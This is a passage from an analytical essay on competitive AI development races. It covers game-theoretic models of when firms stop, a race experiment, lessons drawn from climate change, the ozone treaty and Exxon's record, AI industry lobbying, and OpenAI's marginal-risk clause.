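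Firms may also disagree about the danger. If one puts it at 20 percent and another at 5, the first would stop if the second did, but the second would keep building even if the first stopped. Even if firms agree, their incentives may change. If safety research lowered their shared estimate from 20 percent to 5, each would again be tempted to build while the other waited, so a pause that needed no enforcement at first might need it later.

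### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a race that turns from one kind of game into the other. Two firms develop their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of one depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls while development continues. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears, and they keep earning from what they have built.

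Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still, but would carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. The month is worth the risk, so the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, once the technology is more dangerous, another month brings the same gain but a 4 percent chance of disaster. The firm would now want to stop if its rival did, but not alone, because the rival would take its customers and the danger would continue.

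If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the gain equals the danger. If one firm stops there, its rival becomes the only source of danger. The rival would gain too little from continuing to justify the risk, even with its competitor stopped, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race for both. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms.

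Even a race that firms eventually stop can carry a high risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per period and grows by about half each period. If the firms share the market equally whatever their technology, they stop when the cumulative chance that they will have caused a disaster is 22 percent. If a one-period lead would bring a firm 73 percent of the market, they may go on until that chance is 78 percent. (These percentages follow from the example's formulas.) With perfect information about their rivals, the firms stop together, but competition still determines how late they stop.

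### Waiting for the other to stop first

A firm can't always tell whether a rival has stopped. A developer that releases nothing for six months may have given up training more powerful models, or it may be training one in secret. Fudenberg and Koh model this uncertainty as a random delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and it remains exposed to the disaster the rival might cause.

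The main example starts at a point where both firms would already be better off stopping together. A firm that continues raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent a year. The hazard is 1 a year, so if development continues, disaster comes after one year on average. Firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year. If both stop now, each firm's future profits are worth ten years of its current profits. If both race until disaster strikes, they are worth only 1.2 years of its current profits.

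Two firms can still race forever if each expects the other never to stop first and each would take long enough to learn that the other had stopped. But in this example the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. With a shorter delay, stopping first is worthwhile because racing is close to suicidal and even a modest chance that the rival will notice in time is valuable.

With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. The table gives the value of each position in years of current profits.

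| Average time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Stop first | Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |

The second column of values assumes that the rival has already stopped. If neither has, both firms may be waiting for confirmation that won't come, which economists call a war of attrition. In the example, each month that both wait costs a firm about 0.6 years of profits, which is more than it could gain by stopping second if news of a stop took only a month to arrive. So firms that detect each other's stops quickly don't wait long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the race overruns its earlier limit by an average time that is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

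### Trust and faster detection

So far, each firm has known that the other is willing to stop. Suppose instead that each thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type", though the model would be the same if the rival believed the technology was safe.

In the model, the outcome depends on the level of trust. When trust is low, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. When trust is intermediate, firms willing to stop may all stop at once or all race forever, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would rather stop first and hope that its rival follows. Two willing firms might still fail to stop, but the chance of this has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust increases.

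Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop at an agreed moment. Each is tempted to carry on briefly to check that the other has really stopped. Checking takes little time when news arrives quickly, so more firms will want to do it, and the plan fails if they all check first. If one firm plans to stop before the other, faster detection helps, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

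The next table continues the example. Trust here means the probability that the rival is willing to stop at all.

| Average delay in noticing a stop | Trust needed to stop at an agreed moment | Trust needed to stop first | What can happen if trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Both stop together, or both race for ever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Both race for ever |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | One may stop and the other follow |

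At 8.3 percent trust, cutting the delay from three years to one makes an agreed stop impossible and leaves the firms no other way to stop. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months. Even at a delay of six months, the probability that two willing firms race for ever could be as high as 90 percent. If trust were 20 percent, that probability would be at most 12 percent.

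These levels of trust are low because the example assumes so much danger that a firm gives up little by trusting its rival. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, with a delay of three years, the firms would need 38 percent trust to stop together and 50 percent to stop first. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much trust OpenAI or Google would need. More important for policy, a small improvement in monitoring can make an agreement harder to keep when the parties barely trust each other.

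This result is about whether a rival has stopped, while Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness, discussed earlier, was about how capable rivals are. An inspector could in principle report that training had stopped without revealing how capable the unfinished model was.

Real firms can restart after a pause, which would make a rival's stop less reassuring. Fudenberg and Koh leave this out of *Racing to Ruin*, although their other paper lets firms keep adjusting their speed. Their main model also assumes that the danger comes only from further development, whereas an AI system that a company has already released can still do harm after the company stops. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm in their model stops completely if its rival does, whereas the firms in Gan's model slow down only partly when one of them holds back.

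### An experiment with people playing companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the two companies split if they tied.

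A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all its points. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that company had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. They also expected people with a greater appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose unsafe development about equally often. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it somewhat more often than the others.

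The higher maximum may have made so little difference partly because the rules made one unsafe round a very good bet in both groups. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A company that also always plays safe ties and expects 59 points. If it plays unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize. Its chance of a setback is 10 percent in the 90 percent group and 7 percent in the 60 percent group, so it expects 99 and 103 points respectively.

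When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a participant chose unsafe development were 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This fits an assurance game, in which people hold back if they expect others to, but it may also reflect some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. Among participants who had just played safe and were about level with their rival, the link was less than half as strong in an analysis that allowed for such differences as in a comparable one that did not, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

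The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two similar analyses. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, in which those who were ahead were more likely to keep playing unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han say they found these patterns by exploring the data, and that the patterns don't establish what caused people's choices.

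Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risks than they would alone. It also doesn't test whether people neglect harm to others, because a setback hurt only the company that suffered it. In experiments on climate thresholds, by contrast, the whole group loses if it fails to prevent the damage.

Playing for points online is also very different from deciding whether a company should train a new model. Participants had two minutes to make each choice, while a company can spend months on the decision and have its directors, engineers and lawyers debate it. A company may also know its rivals well and have billions of dollars at stake. Companies could be less inclined to copy a rival because more people check each decision, or more inclined because investors compare them with competitors every quarter. Participants also had no way to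 stop, make a binding promise or inspect a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments, which would come closer to testing what Hassabis said he would do.

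## The comparison with fossil fuels and climate change

Critics of AI companies often compare them with oil companies, which kept selling oil after their own scientists had warned that burning it would heat the planet. The comparison combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that AI risk resembles climate change because many parties damage something they share. The second is that AI companies resemble oil companies in playing down the danger and fighting laws that would limit it.

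### The shared resource

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage with the others, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, because polluters put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something useful out. His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that people accept because the rules bind everyone else too.

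The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that users can sometimes work out such rules themselves. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fishermen at Alanya in Turkey who listed the good fishing spots along their coast and drew lots for starting places each September. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so all the boats had a turn at the best ones. Policing took almost no effort, because a cheat would meet the boat whose turn it was. In the lasting arrangements Ostrom studied, the users generally knew who was entitled to use the resource, had a say in the rules, watched each other, and punished a first offence lightly.

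For fossil fuels, the shared resource is the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without dangerous warming. Each tonne emitted leaves less of it for everyone. Countries have to ration this capacity to keep the climate stable, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* counts a stable climate as a public good.

It is harder to say what AI developers use up. The candidates suggested earlier were public trust, which one firm's accident could damage for all of them, and society's ability to cope when something goes wrong. Suppose the people who repair the world's software can fix a thousand serious flaws a month. Each new model that helps attackers find flaws uses part of that capacity, whichever firm released it.

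The developers have more reason to protect public trust than to protect society's ability to cope. They lose customers when trust collapses, but hospitals and banks suffer most of the damage when attackers exploit flaws before anyone repairs them. The fishermen of Alanya would have suffered most of the losses if the fish had run out, which helps explain why they could govern themselves well. AI developers would bear less of the damage, and they can't see each other's training runs as easily as fishermen see each other's boats.

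The herders in Hardin's story add animals because the grass is free, and would do so even if they didn't care about outdoing one another. AI developers hurry partly to take business from their rivals, so they have a further reason to use the shared resource quickly.

### Where the two problems differ

| | Fossil fuels | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| How harm builds up | Steadily with each tonne, with possible thresholds | Steadily for some harms, perhaps suddenly for a catastrophe |
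| Who causes it | Billions of users and thousands of producers | A handful of frontier developers, and people who misuse their systems |
| What causes it | Ordinary use | Mostly failure or misuse |
| Delay | Decades | Possibly a few years |
| Harm to the producer | Small compared with the total | Small for most harms, total in an extinction |
| Substitutes | Wind, solar and nuclear power | Narrower AI systems, existing models, human work |
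| Unit of measurement | A tonne of carbon dioxide | None |

The AI problem looks easier because it involves only a small number of firms. An agreement among five companies is simpler to negotiate than one among nearly 200 countries, and each company has a much larger effect on the outcome than any motorist has on the climate. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a country's size can matter in climate policy too. If the world cannot avoid a catastrophe unless China and the United States both cut emissions, each has a reason to cut once it is confident that enough others will. But if the leading AI firms stop, the next few may take their place.

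Burning petrol releases carbon dioxide even when the engine works perfectly. Most of the AI catastrophes that people fear, by contrast, involve a system that does something its developer did not want or a person who misuses it. A safe system could in principle provide the benefits without the catastrophe, so safety research might solve the problem in a way that engine research could not. Some harms would still occur when the system works as intended, such as accountants losing their jobs because it does their work well.

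A 2026 article in Resources, a magazine about energy and the environment, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that both risks are global and possibly irreversible, but that AI's worst effects could arrive within several years instead of decades or centuries. The shorter delay should deter executives more, because they may still be running the company, or at least be alive, when the harm occurs. It also leaves legislators much less time to act. The article borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong climate policy if it would be bad enough. That reasoning applies to AI, but it supports a measure only if that measure reduces the danger enough to justify its cost.

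Coal has substitutes, such as wind turbines, that also produce electricity, but no other product offers all the abilities that people hope for from advanced AI without its dangers. However, no economy depends on AI systems that nobody has built. A country that gave up coal in 1990 would have had to shut down factories and leave homes cold, while a country that paused the development of more capable AI could keep using the models it had. A pause might delay cures and higher incomes, which could be a great loss, but it would not take away what people already have.

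AI risk has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and this may be the most serious difference for policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so a government can tax each tonne without knowing anything about the emitter. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, which the EU already uses to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how well their developers have tested and secured them. A tax on computing power would charge both developers the same amount however careful they were, so it would discourage them from training large models but give them no reason to make those models safer.

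*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that time helps with other shared problems but not with AGI. It says overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas and become assurance games because the damage becomes visible, the gain from cheating shrinks and countries meet repeatedly. By contrast, it says, AI capability does not run out with use, a rival's lead or lax safety culture is hard to see, and the race might have only one round. The post adds humanity as a third player whose best outcome is mutual restraint. Countries also prefer that outcome above all others in the long-run climate game, but each AI developer would still prefer to race while its rival held back.

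The post is too optimistic about climate and perhaps too pessimistic about AI. A small country gains no more from cutting its own emissions when climate damage is visible, and fishermen have often kept fishing until a fishery collapsed. AI developers have also already interacted over many rounds, since they release new models every few months, and an early accident short of a catastrophe could change their behaviour. The post concedes that the race would become an assurance game if developers thought the winner would probably lose control of what it built, but they would have to think so before that loss of control happened.

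### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Experimenters have turned the climate problem into games in which everyone can lose money if the group does too little. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, a fair share of €20 each, the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

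| Chance of losing everything if the fund falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The students facing a 10 percent risk were right not to pay, because paying would have cost them more than the expected loss. The failures at 90 percent are more worrying. Five groups narrowly missed a target that would have left every member far better off, so they paid most of the cost and still faced the loss. Everyone in those groups knew the danger, and nobody could profit from the disaster. A group could still fail just because its members doubted that the others would pay, or hoped that the others would pay a little extra.

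The students in these games knew how much their group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, like the gradual benefit of lower emissions. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges.

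In the basic version, the group needed exactly 150 chips. In a second version, the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In a third, the number of chips needed was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200. In a fourth, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain numbers after everyone had contributed. The table gives average group totals.

| What was uncertain | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips contributed | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
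|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when groups didn't know how many chips would prevent the disaster, but uncertainty about how bad it would be made no real difference. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the number, 16 contributed so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80 percent chance of disaster, and all four lost the spin of the wheel. Most students in the 20 groups gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent of those who knew the number gave at least what they had pledged.

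The prices explain why. When the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine students give 15 each, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by giving 15 chips too, which costs €6. This makes the known threshold an assurance game. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student who buys the chip, and every chip also pays each student 5 cents, so the total benefit to the group is €2. The uncertainty therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because each student gains by keeping the euro even though the group would gain if the student spent it.

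Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. With the prices above, buying an expensive chip is in a player's own interest only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. The results fit this prediction well. According to Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, four of ten groups avoided disaster when the range was 10 chips wide, but none did when it was 20 or more.

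Hurlstone, White and Newell also ran an experiment with less discouraging results, in which 240 people played a game like that of Milinski and colleagues, where players can respond to each other over ten rounds. When players knew that their group needed $120, the average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 percent. When the amount could be anything up to $240, the chance was 42 percent. Some groups then received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A warning that the amount lay between $84 and $156 did not help. A warning that it lay between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 percent, but there were only ten groups in each condition, so the increase could be due to luck. Only two of those ten groups reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, although it would have cost each person only about $2 more than the $20 needed to reach the middle of the range.

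### An unknown danger line for AI

Nobody knows at what level of capability, if any, AI would become uncontrollable. The experiments suggest that agreeing on how terrible this would be won't make developers hold back. To hold back, participants needed to know that their own restraint would determine whether the loss occurred, and they did not need to know how large it would be.

Suppose that three developers would each lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, which happens if their combined work crosses a danger line. The line is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 40 months of work, counting each firm's months separately. A firm that holds back for a month lowers the chance of crossing the line by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $25 billion to that firm and $75 billion to all three together. If holding back costs the firm $50 billion that its rivals do not gain, it won't do so, although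 the three together would be better off if it did. If better testing narrowed the range to 20 months, holding back would be worth $50 billion to the firm, which would then break even.

With only three firms, the gap between what is good for one and what is good for all is much smaller than in a group of ten students or a world of nearly 200 countries. The comparison is less favourable to AI in other respects. The students all knew that a danger line existed, while some developers doubt that AI has one. The experimenters could also state the uncertainty about where the line was as a number of chips, but it is unclear what locating an AI danger line to within 10 percent would mean. When a group failed, nobody outside it lost anything, so the games cannot show how players would treat strangers.

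Students playing for small sums are weak evidence of how executives or diplomats would behave, but Barrett and Dannenberg's results match what countries did about climate change. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, countries agreed to keep warming below 2 degrees, and they then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. Vague warnings may still be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. A test that showed developers they were close to a specific danger could increase cooperation much more, provided it was precise and they all believed it.

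### How governments protected the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They also destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation high in the atmosphere. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about this in 1974. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to ban it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Production has almost ceased, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

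Like frontier AI, CFCs came from a small number of companies. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It disputed the science for years, then supported international limits in 1986. By then it expected to be able to make substitutes, and limits would create a market for them. The substitutes cost more than CFCs and would not sell if competitors could keep offering the cheaper product.

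As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, the treaty's members also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a country can save $3 billion by staying out, but loses $500 million in trade for every country that has joined. If two others have joined, it loses only $1 billion in trade and is better off outside. Once seven have joined, it would lose $3.5 billion in trade, so it joins too, which adds to the loss the next country would face by staying out.

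The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites a US government estimate that cutting them unilaterally would cost the country $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* uses the term "privileged group" for parties with so much to gain that they will provide a public good whatever others do. It suggests that some states may be in this position with AI, but warns that they may speed up the race if they act separately.

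The Montreal Protocol shows that a few producers can give up a profitable and dangerous product under a rule that binds them all. AI lacks two conditions that made this easier. CFCs had replacements that did the same job, and those replacements came from the companies that would lose the CFC business. The AI equivalent would be a safer system that the leading developers could sell at a profit once a rule had removed the cheaper, riskier ones. Developers may find one, but governments cannot count on it. The protocol's trade restrictions have a closer equivalent in AI, since a country or company that lost access to advanced chips and large markets would find it hard to keep up.

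The success of the Montreal Protocol also led other industries to organise early. According to Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, American industry had seen the protocol impose mandatory cuts on chemical companies, and it set out to prevent the same for carbon emissions.

### What Exxon knew and what the industry said

Exxon's scientists began warning its executives about global warming in the 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how accurate those warnings were. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with outside researchers.

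Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with the warming that followed. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent academic and government work. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, in which 100 percent means perfect agreement with the observed temperatures and anything below zero is worse than assuming no change. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

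In 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not then confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013. Five of the 12 documents that contained the company scientists' projections were papers in the scientific literature, so the company was contradicting findings that its own staff had published. Supran and Oreskes have provided expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral observers, but readers can check the projections against the temperature record.

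Companies did much of the lobbying collectively. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and by 1991 it had 79 members. Brulle found that electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45 percent of the membership on average, while oil and gas companies made up only 15 percent. Businesses that burned or carried fossil fuels were therefore at least as prominent as those that extracted oil.

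The coalition relied on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cuts would damage the economy, and American action was pointless or unfair unless developing countries acted too. In December 1995, its own scientific advisers told it in a memo that almost all the contrarian scientific arguments were false. The coalition continued to claim that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts, and joined attacks on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter on human influence in a major international report. One economist who wrote cost studies for the coalition later admitted that they had deliberately not fully examined the cost of doing nothing.

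The coalition consistently favoured voluntary measures, and Brulle reports that it claimed a pivotal role in keeping President Clinton's 1993 climate plan voluntary. In 1997 it helped win a 95–0 Senate vote against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. It then worked with trade associations on a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits for rich countries. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Brulle notes that many other groups also opposed climate action, so nobody can say how much the coalition contributed to this outcome.

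### What AI companies say and lobby for

The leaders of several AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe. By contrast, Lee Raymond, the former chief executive of Exxon, never told the public that oil had a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending in disaster. The AI companies' record on legislation is more mixed.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue those whose failures contributed to a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make rules of this kind. Anthropic asked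 for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Elon Musk also supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

The next dispute was over whether states should regulate AI at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a federal framework that would protect developers from a growing number of state laws. The House of Representatives soon passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued publicly against the ban. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it.

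By then, spending on elections had begun. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours one national set of AI rules over many state ones, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into political committees of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

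These sums are large by the standards of the climate dispute. The Global Climate Coalition's recorded spending was $8.3 million. Adding the whole $13 million advertising campaign brings the total to about $21 million, or just over $40 million adjusted for inflation. Leading the Future began with more than twice that amount, although the coalition was only one of several groups fighting climate policy.

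Opponents of AI laws now repeat two of the coalition's three arguments, that regulation would hurt the economy and that it would give the lead to another country, now usually China. The arguments may be correct this time, or may have been partly correct the first time, since developing countries' emissions did grow enormously. Fifty different state laws could also be a real burden, but a company that wants to avoid all regulation has the same reason to oppose them as a company that wants good federal laws. According to the Resources article, AI companies have for years pushed for the federal government to intervene. Their response to a specific, binding bill in Congress will be better evidence of what they want than a general request.

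The AI industry is also more divided than the fossil fuel lobby was. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1996, seven years after the coalition began, and most of the major oil and car companies left later still. AI developers took opposite sides on SB 1047, the first serious AI bill, and some in the industry now spend money to oppose what others are funding. It is therefore misleading to speak of what "the AI companies" want, and legislators have an ally inside the industry that they lacked in the 1990s.

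### Whether the comparison is fair

AI executives can reasonably object that they have publicised the danger, while oil executives denied it. An honest warning lets voters and governments respond, and it makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance in court. It can also benefit the company, because saying that a product might overthrow civilisation makes it sound powerful enough to be worth buying, and strict rules may suit established firms. An Astral Codex Ten blog post, written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known language model, describes a hypothetical rule that would allow only three big companies to do advanced AI research, slowly and carefully, and says those companies would be delighted. Since a warning can be both sincere and profitable, its sincerity doesn't settle whether the company will act on it.

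Exxon's scientists predicted roughly correctly how much the temperature would rise per decade. Nobody can yet forecast the risk from AI with comparable confidence, and experts disagree enormously about it. A developer that doubts the danger is therefore not in the same position as an oil executive who contradicted his own research department. The comparison would be much closer if a developer's internal tests revealed a specific danger and the developer told the public something else.

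AI companies also employ researchers to make their systems safer. Astral Codex Ten jokes that this is roughly as if oil companies and Greenpeace belonged to one happy "fossil fuel community" and attended the same parties. The arrangement has advantages, because the companies give safety researchers money and access to the newest models, and the researchers can change the product itself, whereas climate scientists at Exxon could not have made petrol burn without releasing carbon dioxide.

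Still, Exxon also had excellent scientists. Their work was accurate, partly public and available to management, but the company opposed limits on emissions anyway. A company with capable safety researchers can probably find out about dangers, but their presence is only weak evidence that it will give up revenue because of what they find.

A full assessment of AI should include its benefits, but fossil fuels also made people richer, so large benefits do not distinguish the two industries or excuse avoidable harm. A government could tax emissions from oil while letting people keep its benefits, and it could require more tests of AI while letting people use it. However, excessive caution about one danger can prolong another. Astral Codex Ten mentions American restrictions on nuclear power as rules that effectively stopped an industry, and nuclear plants could have replaced a great deal of coal.

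### Which lessons apply to AI

The fossil fuel record is good evidence that a company can understand a harm, employ people who measure it well, and continue to cause it. External harm is enough to explain this, because most of the damage from Exxon's products fell on others. The record is much weaker evidence about the effects of racing, because an oil company doesn't need to beat its rivals to a decisive invention, and even a world monopoly would have sold oil and warmed the planet. Evidence that competition makes AI developers take more risk has to come from AI itself or from industries with similar races.

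The political history of fossil fuels applies partly to AI. Industries that face mandatory limits have good reason to offer voluntary ones, and the Global Climate Coalition shows how long that can delay binding rules. But AI companies may not all do the same, since some have already supported laws that others opposed. The methods of climate activists don't transfer easily either. Astral Codex Ten argues that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the ones most capable of shame, and so might let firms that care less about safety take the lead. This argument only works if the companies that can be shamed are more careful and are close to being overtaken, and a firm could use it to excuse almost anything. But AI does differ from oil in this respect, because a barrel of oil does the same damage whoever sells it.

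A carbon tax has no direct equivalent for AI, and governments cannot safely wait for damage to build up as it has with the climate. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol was signed nine years after Hansen's testimony on global warming, and the United States never ratified it. If the most dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, a political process that long would finish after developers had built them.

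## How AI developers have behaved under competition

If competition makes AI developers less careful, we would expect a firm to cut its safety work when a rival comes close, and to drop its promises once keeping them would lose it business. A firm that gives up something valuable to protect outsiders while its rivals carry on as before is evidence against the claim, at least for that firm.

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without Google and Anthropic. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's own past, when it had fewer serious rivals, but much else has changed since then. Its models have become more dangerous, which should make it more careful, and its testing tools have improved, which lets it finish testing sooner. Comparing firms doesn't help either, because they all have rivals. It would help to know what tests a firm had planned before a rival's surprise launch and which of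 them it then ran, but outsiders rarely see such plans.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines two levels of danger. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. The policy requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

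A clause headed "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

The clause isn't unreasonable in itself. Suppose a safeguard costs OpenAI $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of damage by criminals. If a rival then releases an equally capable system with no safeguard, most of the criminals can switch to it, and OpenAI's safeguard prevents only $20 million of damage. A developer that counted the costs and benefits to everyone would drop the safeguard too.

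This reasoning causes trouble when several firms follow it. Suppose three firms each block 90 percent of dangerous requests, and one cuts this to 50 percent to please its customers. The other two can then each drop to 55 percent and truthfully say they have added little danger, because criminals could already use the first firm. If the first firm later regrets its decision and returns to 90 percent, it will achieve little, because criminals can now use the other two. All three may stay at these lower levels although they would jointly prefer to return to 90 percent. OpenAI's condition that it remain stricter than the careless firm slows the decline but does not prevent it.

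The clause could also discourage carelessness, since a rival gains less from dropping a safeguard if it expects OpenAI to follow. This works only if the rival believes that OpenAI would notice and respond. OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

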